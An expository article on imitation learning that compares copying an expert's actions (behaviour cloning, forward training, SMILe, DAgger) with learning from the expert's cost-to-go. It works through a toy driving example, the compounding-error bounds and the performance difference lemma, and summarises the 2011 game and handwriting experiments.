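# Imitating an expert's actions versus learning from the expert's cost-to-go

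## Experts, costs and sequential decisions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from an expert that already makes them well. The expert may be a person, such as a driver, or another program, such as a planning algorithm that is too slow to use in real time. Researchers apply it to robots, game-playing programs and programs that build a long output piece by piece, such as a transcribed word. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that the aim is ambiguous, because some tasks require the expert's exact behaviour while others allow a different route to a similar result. One can therefore train a learner to pick the action the expert would pick, or to pick an action after which the expert could still finish the task at low cost.

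### States, policies and costs

A car is driving on a road with a ditch along the right-hand side. At each time step, the car is in one of three *states*: the centre of the road, the edge, or the ditch. The driver has three *actions*. Steering right moves the car from the centre to the edge, or from the edge into the ditch. Going straight keeps it in the centre, but a car at the edge slides into the ditch because the road slopes there. Steering left moves it from the edge to the centre, and a car already in the centre stays there. A car in the ditch stays in the ditch whatever the driver does.

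A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The learner's *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies it can represent. The expert's policy is written π*, although the expert need not be perfect. Here the expert steers straight in the centre and left at the edge. In the ditch it also steers straight, but this has no effect. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run. In this example, T is ten and the car starts in the centre.

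Each step has a cost C(s,a), which depends on the state s and the action a. The car pays 1 for every step it spends in the ditch and 0 otherwise. The *task cost* J(π) is the expected total when π drives from start to finish:

J(π) = E[C(s₁,a₁) + C(s₂,a₂) + … + C(s_T,a_T)]

The expert's task cost is 0. Papers that speak of rewards use the same quantity with the sign reversed, and maximise it.

The *cost-to-go* Q*(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert drive from then on. It depends on how many steps remain. Suppose the car is at the edge at step 4. If it steers left, the expert keeps it on the road and the cost-to-go is 0. If it goes straight, it is in the ditch for steps 5 to 10 and the cost-to-go is 6. Suppose instead that the car is in the centre at step 4 and steers right. The expert would not have done this, but it then takes over at the edge and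 steers back, so the cost-to-go is still 0. The *excess cost* of an action is its cost-to-go minus the expert's expected cost from the same state. Going straight at the edge has an excess cost of 6, and steering right in the centre has none.

### The learner's actions decide which states it meets

A program that labels photographs does not influence which photograph comes next. Ordinary supervised learning relies on this because it assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A driving program violates this assumption as soon as it makes a mistake, because its actions affect what it sees next.

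Suppose a learner trains on recordings of many expert runs, in which every state is the centre of the road. The learner copies the expert well there, going straight 98% of the time and steering right the other 2%. The recordings contain no examples of the edge, so the learner goes straight there too, as it nearly always does at the centre.

Each policy π has its own *state distribution*, d_π, which is the average share of the T steps that a car following π spends in each state. The expert spends all its time in the centre, while over ten steps the learner spends about 91% of its time in the centre, 2% at the edge and 7% in the ditch. One slip in the centre takes the car to the edge and then into the ditch, where it stays until the end. Doubling the horizon from ten to twenty steps therefore more than quadruples the learner's task cost, from about 0.69 to about 3.06. If the car met a fresh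 state from the expert's distribution at every step, the expected number of wrong actions would only double, from 0.2 to 0.4.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of how errors compound when a learned policy influences its own future inputs. The resulting bound grows with the square of the horizon.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a video game from recordings of a person's driving and soon left the road. The usual causes of failure in supervised learning did not explain this. A linear predictor was rich enough for the task, the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error, and a very large set of recordings did not help. Standard supervised learning tests missed the problem because they used states from the person's driving, while the program had to steer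 in states reached by its own.

The obvious remedy is to train on the states the learner itself will meet, but nobody knows these beforehand. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, assume that the dynamics are unknown and complex, so the only way to sample d_π is to run π. Each change to the policy then changes the distribution on which it needs to do well. Methods such as SMILe and DAgger deal with this by alternating between running a policy and retraining it. The policy that produces the training states is called the *roll-in* policy, and the choice between the expert, the learner and a mixture of the two matters a great deal.

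### The loss in training and the cost of the task

A learner often cannot minimise the task cost C. Ross and colleagues allow for the case in which C is neither known nor observed and the learner has only the expert's behaviour. The learner then minimises a *surrogate loss* in place of C. The usual surrogate is a *disagreement loss*, which penalises any difference from the expert's action. The simplest version is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it matches. Smoother versions, such as the squared difference between two steering angles, are easier to optimise.

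For some tasks the surrogate and the cost are the same. If the user wants a program that predicts what the expert will do, for example, each wrong prediction is the cost. For the car, the surrogate and the cost differ, and a second learner, the weaver, shows by how much. It steers right 10% of the time in the centre and always steers left at the edge.

| | Original learner | Weaver |
|---|---|---|
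| Disagreement on the expert's states | 2% | 10% |
| Disagreement on its own states | about 3.5% | about 9% |
| Task cost over ten steps | about 0.69 | 0 |

The weaver disagrees with the expert more often on both sets of states, yet it never enters the ditch. Testing the learner on its own states, rather than the expert's, counts mistakes in the right places but still gives each mistake the same weight. *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a similar example of two policies that leave the expert's path equally often. One policy's mistake amounts to a lane change and the other's to a crash, but counting disagreements does not distinguish between them.

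Disagreement is still of some use as a measure, because a learner that never disagreed with the expert in the states it visited would have the expert's task cost. The measure is inadequate when some disagreement is unavoidable and the learner has to choose in which states to disagree.

### No-regret learning

The guarantees for methods that alternate between running and retraining rest on *online learning*, a theory of prediction that does not assume the future resembles the past. In each round, the learner commits to a choice, then finds out what every choice would have lost. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of losses. A guessing game from Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*, can be adapted to the car. The learner picks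 a steering setting between 0 (straight) and 1 (hard left), then finds out the right setting, and its loss is the squared difference. It starts at 0.5 and afterwards plays the average of the past right settings, a strategy known as follow-the-leader because it repeats whatever would have done best so far. Suppose the right settings in three rounds are 1, 0 and 1. The learner plays 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and its losses are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.5. The best fixed setting, 2/3, would have lost 0.67 in total, so the regret is 0.83, or 0.28 per round. Orabona proves that this strategy's regret after N rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln N for any sequence of right settings, which is at most about 0.03 per round after a thousand rounds.

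How well follow-the-leader works depends on the loss. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University's notes, the answers are 1, 0, 1, the learner can guess only 0 or 1, and each wrong guess has a loss of 1. Follow-the-leader, choosing 0 in a tie, guesses 0, 1, 0 and is wrong every time, while always guessing 1 would be wrong only once. If the answers keep alternating, follow-the-leader's regret never falls below half a mistake per round. With squared loss, the average of past answers moves less and less as rounds accumulate, but with all-or-nothing loss a single answer can flip the choice. The analysis of DAgger, which is a form of follow-the-leader, therefore assumes a *strongly convex* loss, one that curves upward everywhere as the squared loss does.

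In imitation learning a round is one pass of running and retraining, and the choice is a whole policy. Ross and colleagues define the loss in round i as the average surrogate loss on the states that the current policy πᵢ visits:

ℓᵢ(π) = the average of ℓ(s,π) over states s drawn from d_πᵢ

A no-regret learner then guarantees that

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N, where γ_N goes to 0 as N grows.

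The first term is the one to control, since it scores each policy on its own states. But the guarantee is relative, so if every policy in the class does badly on the collected states, the regret can be zero while the loss is high. The comparison also scores the best fixed policy on the states the learner visited, not on the states that policy would have reached itself. The Carnegie Mellon notes illustrate this with a large investor whose purchases move prices. Even if the investor has low regret at the prices that occurred, different trades might have led to different prices and a better result.

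### What an expert can provide

The least demanding kind of access to an expert is a set of *recorded trajectories*. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 system that Bagnell regards as the seminal work of the field. Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle, collected pairs of coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Some data sets contain only the states an expert passed through and not the actions, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat learning from these as a separate problem. In the example of the car by the ditch, a recording of the expert shows only driving at the centre of the road.

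An expert who stays available can give an *action label on request*, naming the action to take in a state the learner has reached. Ross and colleagues had a person label images from the racing game Super Tux Kart, including images from the learner's own laps, with the correct joystick position between −1 and 1. At the edge of the road, the label would be "left". As Bagnell describes this scheme, the correction goes into the data set and does not move the kart. A neural-network expert can return a probability for every action rather than a single action, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve the word "teacher" for that case.

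A third possibility is a *continuation*, in which the expert takes over from whatever state the learner has reached. In Ross and colleagues' experiments with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact results of future actions. In some runs the planner chose the actions for a share of the steps, which also freed Mario from obstacles where the learner had got stuck. If the expert continues to the end of the task after a trial action, the run is a *roll-out*, and the costs along the way add up to one sample of Q*(s,a). *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduces AggreVaTe, a method that uses this kind of access. If the car goes straight at the edge at step 4 and the expert then takes the wheel, the run will record six steps in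 the ditch. Trying a left turn from the same spot requires returning the car to it, which is routine in a simulator and may be impossible on a road.

Finally, the expert may supply a *numerical cost-to-go* directly, without a roll-out. People can rarely do this precisely, but a program can when it has the correct answer. Ross and colleagues also worked with about 6,600 handwritten words, which the learner read one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next. The training data contain the correct spelling, so an expert that knows the word will get all the remaining letters right. If the cost is the number of wrong letters, the excess cost of a candidate letter is therefore 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is not. Here the cost-to-go gives the same information as the label, since every wrong letter has the same cost. At the edge of the road it gives more, because the label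 is only "left", while the cost-to-go also shows that going straight would have a cost of six.

Each of these signals requires something different from the expert, and the later ones also require a cost that someone can define and measure. Anyone choosing among them needs to know which one leads to a policy with low task cost.

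## Training a learner to copy the expert's actions

Four procedures need only the expert's actions. All minimise a disagreement loss, and they differ mainly in the roll-in policy. Behaviour cloning uses only the expert for roll-in, while forward training, SMILe and DAgger also use the learner, each in a different way.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on recordings of the expert, stored as pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. Training picks the policy in Π with the lowest average disagreement loss on those pairs. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no simulator and no expert on call. Pomerleau's 1989 driving network, ALVINN, was essentially trained by behaviour cloning, but Bagnell notes that Pomerleau also used synthetic examples, online learning and an emphasis on hard cases, which helped with the unfamiliar states that follow a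 mistake.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much those unfamiliar states can cost. Let ε be the learner's rate of disagreement on the states the expert visits, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T is unsurprising, since a learner that errs at rate ε over T steps makes Tε mistakes. The other comes from the time each mistake has left to do damage. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), give a short version of the argument. Let εₜ be the disagreement rate at step t, so that ε is the average of the εₜ. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From then on the learner may be in states that the recordings do not cover, and the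 bound assumes the worst: a cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, or T − t + 1 in all. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives

Tε₁ + (T−1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

A mistake at step 1 can spoil the whole run, while a mistake at step T can spoil only the last step.

For the car by the ditch, ε is 0.02, so the bound allows an extra cost of 2 over ten steps. The actual extra cost was about 0.69. Much of the gap comes from the last inequality, because with a 2% chance of a slip at every step, the sum on the left is only 1.1. Accounting for the two steps the car needs to reach the ditch after a slip lowers the sum to 0.72. The small difference that remains is because the car can slip only once.

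Some tasks come closer to the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a formula of Kääriäinen's for sequence prediction, which applies to a program that predicts a string made up of two different symbols, each from the one before. In training, the previous symbol is always correct, and the program errs once in a thousand predictions. In use, it predicts from its own previous output, so one error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error reverses the first. Over 100 symbols, the expected number of wrong ones is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 at the training error rate and a bound of 10.

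Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example has a policy with error rate ε and a quadratic extra cost. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would match the expert's task cost exactly on this task after a single recorded run, which weakens the example as evidence against cloning. They then construct tasks on which quadratic growth is unavoidable even for a learner that can query the expert, so the benefit of asking for more labels depends on the task.

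The learner only has to do well in the states it will reach. Bagnell argues against trying to record the expert in every possible situation, because there are far too many possible camera images and perhaps no policy in the class could handle them all.

### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each time step, in order. The policy π₁ learns from the expert's first decision. To train π₂, one runs π₁ for one step, then hands control to the expert and records its action at step 2. To train π₃, one runs π₁ and then π₂ before the expert takes over, and so on up to step T.

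Suppose π₁ steers the car right by mistake in 2% of runs. In those runs the car is at the edge at step 2 and the expert steers left, so π₂ trains on examples of how to get back. Each policy trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use, so a low training loss means a low loss in use. The expected number of disagreements over a run is Tε, where ε is now the disagreement rate on the learner's own states. The extra task cost also grows in proportion to T if the expert can recover from any single mistake at little extra cost. Where one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, the guarantee is no better than cloning's.

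Bagnell considers Forward training a good solution when the horizon is short and fixed and data are plentiful. It is impractical for a racing game. The kart in Ross and colleagues' experiments made about 1,000 steering decisions a lap, so Forward training would need about 1,000 policies, each trained after the one before it. Training could not stop early, because the kart would need all of them to complete a lap.

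### SMILe

The second remedy, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), produces one policy for all time steps, in the form of a random mixture. It resembles SEARN, an earlier method for structured prediction. It starts from π₀, which always takes the expert's action. In round n, one runs the current mixture πₙ₋₁, records the expert's action in every state visited, and trains a new policy π̂ₙ on that round's data. The mixture then becomes

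πₙ = πₙ₋₁ + α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹(π̂ₙ − π₀)

In round n, the update moves a probability of α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ from the expert to the new policy. With α = 0.1, the mixture after one round takes the expert's action at 90% of steps and π̂₁'s action at 10%. After two rounds, the shares are 81% for the expert, 10% for π̂₁ and 9% for π̂₂. The expert's share after n rounds is (1−α)ⁿ, which is about 12% after 20 rounds. Each round changes the mixture only slightly, so each new policy trains on states close to those the next mixture will reach.

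The finished learner has to work without the expert, so the last step removes the expert and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1:

π̃_N = (π_N − (1−α)^N π₀) / (1 − (1−α)^N)

Removing the expert is safe only once its share has become tiny. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) gives the condition from the original analysis: after (2/α) ln T rounds, removing the expert adds at most 1 to the task cost. By then the expert's share is at most 1/T², so the chance that it would have acted during a run is at most 1/T, and a ruined run costs at most T. For a lap of 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, the condition requires about 138 rounds. The full guarantee, in which cost grows nearly in proportion to T, also requires α to be on the order of 1/T². Taken at face value, this means more than ten million rounds for the same lap.

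The mixture is a further problem. After 20 rounds at α = 0.1, π̂₁ chooses the action on about 11% of steps after rescaling, and π̂₂₀ on 1.5%. The largest share therefore goes to π̂₁, which is just the behaviour clone, because it trained on states from the expert's own driving. Even if all the later policies steer left at the edge of the road, the controller will still pick the clone there about one time in nine and drive into the ditch. Ross and colleagues warn for this reason that a controller produced by SMILe may be unstable.

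### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) keeps the old data instead of the old policies, and ends with a single deterministic policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop has seven steps:

1. Start with an empty data set D and any policy π̂₁ in the class.
2. In round i, form the roll-in policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1−βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, which at each step takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise.
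3. Run πᵢ from start to finish one or more times and keep every state it visits.
4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
5. Add these pairs of state and action to D, alongside the pairs from all earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D, then go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best in validation.

Suppose each round consists of 100 ten-step runs of the car, and the expert drives in the first round. That round gives 1,000 examples, all at the centre of the road, and training on them produces the same policy as before, which slips 2% of the time and goes straight when it is at the edge. This policy drives in the second round. About 17 of the 1,000 states it visits are at the edge, where the expert's label is "left". The next policy trains on all 2,000 examples. If it can tell the edge from the centre, it will steer back after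 a slip, and slips will no longer incur any cost.

Keeping all the data guards against forgetting. If the new policy doesn't slip in round 3, the data from that round contain only the centre, and a policy trained on them alone might again go straight when it is at the edge. The 17 older examples prevent this. Training on all of D also makes DAgger a form of follow-the-leader, and DAgger's guarantee depends on that strategy having low regret.

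βᵢ usually starts at 1, so that the expert chooses the actions in the first round and no initial policy is needed. After that, βᵢ can drop straight to 0 or decay as pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. The theory requires only that the average of the βᵢ tends to 0. Letting the expert take some of the actions in early rounds can help, because a poor policy would fill D with states that a better one will never visit. However, the data then come from πᵢ, while π̂ᵢ is the policy that will eventually act alone. The analysis treats the two as visiting similar states only once βᵢ is below 1/T. For T = 150, roughly the number of decisions in one Super Mario stage, βᵢ falls below 1/T in round 9 with p = 0.5 and in round 49 with p = 0.9.

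Sharing control at random works for a planning program but is difficult for a person. Wang and Kantor (2026) explain in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that constant switching makes the system oscillate, so people find it hard to give good corrections. Many robotics groups therefore let the person decide when to step in. In HG-DAgger, for example, the person takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe. This gives better corrections, but a long stretch of human control can lead the robot away from the states its own policy would have reached. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), the policy runs alone in simulation, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset later corrects short clips from the moments when the policy was most uncertain. Collecting each sample took about 40% less time than with unguided human supervision.

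### The guarantee on disagreement loss

Let ε_N be the lowest average disagreement loss that any single policy in Π achieves on the states from all N rounds. The best of DAgger's policies, each scored on its own states, cannot be worse than their average. If the learner drives alone, the no-regret property implies that this average is at most ε_N + γ_N, where γ_N is the bound on regret per round. Letting the expert drive some of the steps adds a further term, which shrinks as the rounds accumulate. At least one of the policies therefore satisfies

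disagreement loss on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ_N + the term for the expert's driving

With a strongly convex loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to T reduces the last two terms to order 1/T. The total disagreement over a run of T steps is then at most Tε_N plus a constant, whereas a clone can make as many as T²ε mistakes. The result does not identify which policy is the good one, which is why step 7 uses validation, although Bagnell finds that the last policy is often good enough in practice.

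Cloning's ε, however, is measured only on the expert's states, while ε_N is measured on all the states the learner encountered, including those from its bad driving in early rounds, and may well be larger. According to Bagnell, either some policy comes to match the expert with an error of about Tε, or the collected examples become too hard for any policy in the class to fit.

DAgger's theorem also assumes that the loss is convex. In an earlier example, follow-the-leader guessed wrong every time under an all-or-nothing loss, which is not convex. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that other strategies do not help in general. For any horizon of three steps or more, there are tasks on which every learner that picks its policies from Π, at random or otherwise, has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The common workaround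 is a convex loss such as the squared difference. But if no policy in the class matches the expert, the policy with the lowest convex loss can be very different from the one that disagrees with the expert least often. Li and Zhang instead propose letting the learner choose mixtures of the policies in Π. DAgger's theorem does not cover deep neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but that the method works remarkably well beyond them.

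The bound above also assumes unlimited runs in every round. With N rounds of m runs each and a loss between 0 and 1, sampling error adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) per step, with probability 1 − δ. Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment collected the equivalent of about 33 full stages per round for 20 rounds. At 95% confidence, this term alone is about 0.09 per step, or 14 over a stage of 150 decisions. The guarantee is therefore too loose to predict much about how well the program will play, and the practical case for DAgger rests on experiments.

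### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared the methods on two video games and a handwriting task, using linear policies that are tiny by current standards.

In Super Tux Kart, the kart moved at a fixed speed around a track floating in space. It could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the centre. The policy set the steering five times a second from the colours of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, and SMILe and DAgger both ran for 20 rounds. The extra laps of human driving were too similar to teach the clone how to recover, and it fell three to four times a lap, according to Bagnell. SMILe, with α = 0.1, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger, with the learner driving alone from round 2 onwards, almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Its steering was also smoother than SMILe's.

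In Super Mario Bros., the policy consisted of four linear classifiers, one for each of the left, right, jump and speed buttons. The score was the average distance Mario travelled in 60 seconds on easy, randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each of the 20 rounds collected 5,000 examples. DAgger scored 2,980 when the learner played alone after the first round and 3,030 with βᵢ = 0.5ⁱ⁻¹, both about 70% of a stage. With βᵢ = 0.9ⁱ⁻¹, it was still improving at the end, when the planner chose more than 13% of the actions. DAgger also beat SMILe and every SEARN setting the researchers tried.

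The clone did badly in this game because the planner always jumps well before it reaches an obstacle, so its recordings never show Mario standing right up against one. The clone often ended up there and stayed stuck. Ross and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the small advantage of 0.5ⁱ⁻¹. When the learner controlled Mario alone, many of the early examples showed him stuck in the same place, whereas occasional help from the planner led to more varied data. The difference was 50 units, about 1% of a stage, which is little reason to tune β.

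The handwriting experiment trained on nine-tenths of the words and tested on the rest, rotating through all ten splits. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained the classifier on inputs that included its own previous predictions and reached 85.5%. The gain is modest compared with the kart result, probably because a wrong prediction changes later inputs so little. Of the 154 input features, 128 are pixels of the current letter and only 26 encode the previous prediction.

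### Later tests

More recent work on robots supports the main finding, that labels from the learner's own states help more than additional recordings of the expert. The clearest comparison is in *DreamVLA*, where Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control a simulated humanoid robot from camera images and a written instruction. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's full state. They began with 200 successful expert runs, then did three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 200 recoveries. To collect a recovery, they restored the simulator to a random moment in a run where the learner had failed and let the expert continue from there. They kept the recording only if the expert succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same model on 800 ordinary expert runs.

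| Success in 100 trials | 200 expert runs | 800 expert runs | 200 expert runs and 600 recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an object from a platform | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% |
| Walk to a platform and pick | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of expert runs made almost no difference, and with 100 trials the six-point gap on the drawer could be due to chance. On picking, adding the recoveries raised the success rate from zero to about half, compared with 89% for the expert. *VR-DAgger* reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot hand, where corrections beat cloning on all three manipulation tasks.

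Expert labels cannot correct every fault in a learner. Bagnell describes a controller that learned through DAgger to fly through a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its crashes came largely from its narrow field of view. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then fly into it sideways while avoiding the next one. Because the controller had no memory, training it on the correct action for each image could not teach it to avoid a tree that was no longer in view.

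### What the labels leave out

Ross and colleagues compared the trained policies by falls and distance, but used neither measure in training. Training minimised the squared difference between the policy's joystick position and the driver's, so an error of 0.2 counted the same in the middle of the track as beside the drop. When the kart fell, the dataset D gained more images and steering labels but no record of the fall.

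The same thing happens with the car. Its 1,000 examples from round 2 include about 17 from the edge, where going straight can put the car in the ditch for up to eight steps, and about 69 from the ditch, where the expert's label is "straight" but no action makes a difference. The ditch therefore counts about four times as much as the edge in that round's disagreement loss.

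## When agreement with the expert fails to measure the task

The *performance difference lemma* gives the right weight for each mistake. It is an exact formula that splits the gap between the learner's task cost and the expert's into contributions from single actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls it one of the most basic tools in the analysis of reinforcement learning. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for policies that maximise a discounted reward. Ross and Bagnell use a short proof for a fixed horizon, in which the learner hands the task to the expert one step later each time.

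### The performance difference lemma

Let J_k be the expected total cost when the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes the run. Then J₀ is the expert's task cost and J_T is the learner's, and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1})

Take one of these changes, J_t − J_{t−1}. In both cases the learner acts for the first t−1 steps, so the costs up to then are the same and the run reaches step t in the same states with the same probabilities. In both cases the expert acts from step t+1 onwards. The only difference is who acts at step t. If the learner takes action a in state s, the expected cost from there is Q*(s,a). If the expert acts, it is the expert's own expected cost from s. The difference is the excess cost of the learner's action, so

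J(π) − J(π*) = the sum over t of the expected excess cost of the learner's action at step t

where the states come from the learner's own runs. This is an equality, and it holds for any two policies.

For the car by the ditch, only failing to steer left at the edge has an excess cost, which is 8 at step 2, 7 at step 3, and so on. The learner that copied the recordings has a 2% chance of being at the edge at step 2, which contributes 0.16, and a 1.96% chance at step 3, which contributes about 0.14. Over all ten steps the total is 0.69, the task cost found earlier. Slips in the centre contribute nothing, so every term is zero for the weaver, which always recovers at the edge.

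We can also swap the roles, averaging over the expert's states and letting the learner finish. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this version to analyse methods that train only on recordings, such as behaviour cloning. The total for the car is still 0.69, but all of it now comes from slips in the centre, because a slip at step 1 leaves this learner in the ditch for eight steps. A cloning method would therefore need the learner's own cost-to-go to weight its examples correctly, and this changes whenever the learner does. When the expert finishes, the cost of each action stays fixed throughout training, and AggreVaTe takes advantage of this.

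### The bound uTε

DAgger has no access to excess costs, but it still has a guarantee on task cost if none of them is too large. Let u be the largest excess cost of any action in any state the learner visits. When the learner takes the expert's action, the excess cost is 0. When it takes a different one, the excess cost is at most u. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of its own states, it does so Tε times in an average run, and the lemma gives

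J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

DAgger's guarantee on disagreement then also bounds task cost. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies has a task cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is again the lowest loss that any policy in the class achieves on the collected states. A large u therefore loosens the bound and increases the number of rounds needed.

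If the task is to do what the expert does, each disagreement costs 1 and u is 1. u is also small when the expert can quickly undo any mistake. A sufficient condition, given by Swamy and colleagues, is that an arbitrary action followed by H−1 expert actions leads to the same distribution over states as H expert actions. If step costs are between 0 and 1, a single mistake then adds at most H to the total cost. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) assumes that a language model can recover in one step when it writes a program, gets feedback and tries again. This is plausible because a bad attempt doesn't prevent the next one from being correct.

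When a mistake does permanent damage, u grows with T, so the bound is of order T²ε, the same growth as for behaviour cloning. For the car, u is 8 over ten steps and 18 over twenty. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) gives the example of a car crash from which even the expert could not recover for the rest of the run. Swamy and colleagues prove that this growth can actually occur, even when the expert labels every state the learner visits. Suppose a car beside a cliff has a 0.1% chance of going over at each step, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step after that. Its expected cost is about 0.045 over ten steps and about 4.8 over a hundred. For the cost to grow only in proportion to T, the chance of a mistake at each step would have to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

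It can be hard to tell in advance whether u is large. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) assumes an expert that occasionally takes a random action, and treats its mistakes as recoverable. This suggests testing how much the task cost rises when a few random actions are added to the expert's runs. But the test measures an average over the states such an expert visits, while u is a maximum. If 2% of the expert's actions in the car were random mistakes, its task cost would be only about 0.007, because it would rarely make a second mistake at the edge, whereas the cloned learner makes one there every time.

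The bound also doesn't help in choosing between policies, because for a given u it always ranks them by their disagreement with the expert. With u = 8, it allows an extra cost of about 2.8 for the cloned learner and about 7.2 for the weaver, although the weaver's actual extra cost is zero.

### Two states that look the same

That ranking can be badly wrong even for a single decision. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork in a path. On 40% of its visits, a gate on the right-hand path is locked, so the expert goes left, and going right would take 9 minutes longer. On the other 60%, the gate is open, so the expert goes right, and going left would take 0.1 minutes longer. The expert knows whether the gate is locked, but the two situations look identical to the robot.

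| The robot always goes | Disagreement with the expert | Expected excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 minutes |
| Left | 60% | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 minutes |

Copying the majority means going right, which has sixty times the excess cost of going left. More data will not change this, because 60% of the labels will still be "right". DAgger doesn't change it either, because the problem isn't which states the labels come from.

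Training the robot to match how often the expert goes each way, rather than to copy only the expert's most common choice, helps a little. The robot would then go right on 60% of visits, with an expected excess cost of about 2.2 minutes. To minimise the expected cost, it should go left whenever the chance of a locked gate is above about 1.1%, where the two expected delays are equal. A robot that copies the expert's most common choice would go left only if that chance were above 50%.

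### The cliff argument

In the paper that introduced AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell describe a learner driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert can only go straight, so its actions are very easy to copy. Ross and Bagnell warn that DAgger, which gives every disagreement the same weight, may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately. Similarly, when a language model is stuck in a repetition loop, its teacher's next word is easy to predict.

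Suppose T is 10 and the road bends left at eight of the ten steps, including the first, and runs straight at the other two. The expert steers left in the bends and goes straight otherwise. One policy always steers left. It stays on the road but scrapes the inside barrier on the two straight stretches, at a cost of 0.1 each time. Another policy always goes straight. It leaves the road at step 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps.

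| | Always left | Always straight |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on its own states | 20% | 10% |
| Disagreement on the expert's states | 20% | 80% |
| Task cost | 0.2 | 9 |

The policy that drives off the cliff has half the loss of the one that stays on the road, when each is measured on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues explicitly set out to find the policy with the lowest loss by this measure, so the argument is a fair criticism of that goal.

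DAgger's update instead fits each new policy to the states that *earlier* policies visited, a distinction that Swamy and colleagues also draw for their variant of DAgger. If the expert drives in the first round, the data consist of eight states labeled "left" and two labeled "straight". A policy that always goes straight disagrees with 80% of these labels, so DAgger rejects it. The next policy stays on the road, and each later round adds more data from the road.

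This holds even if the policy that always goes straight drives in the first round. The data then contain one state on the road, where the expert's label is "left", and nine at the foot of the cliff, where it is "straight". A learner that can tell the two places apart will fit all ten labels by steering left on the road and going straight at the foot of the cliff.

Suppose the learner cannot tell the states apart and has to use one action everywhere. Going straight fits nine of the ten labels, so the next policy also drives off, and every further round adds the same ten examples. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because no policy in the class does better on those states. The bound is exact, because u is 9 and uTε is 9 × 10 × 0.1 = 9.

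A learner this limited can fail in the same way when the expert drives first. If the road bent only at step 1, always going straight would match nine of the expert's ten labels, so even a behaviour clone would choose it and drive off the road. Always steering left would disagree with the expert nine times, but its total cost would be 0.9.

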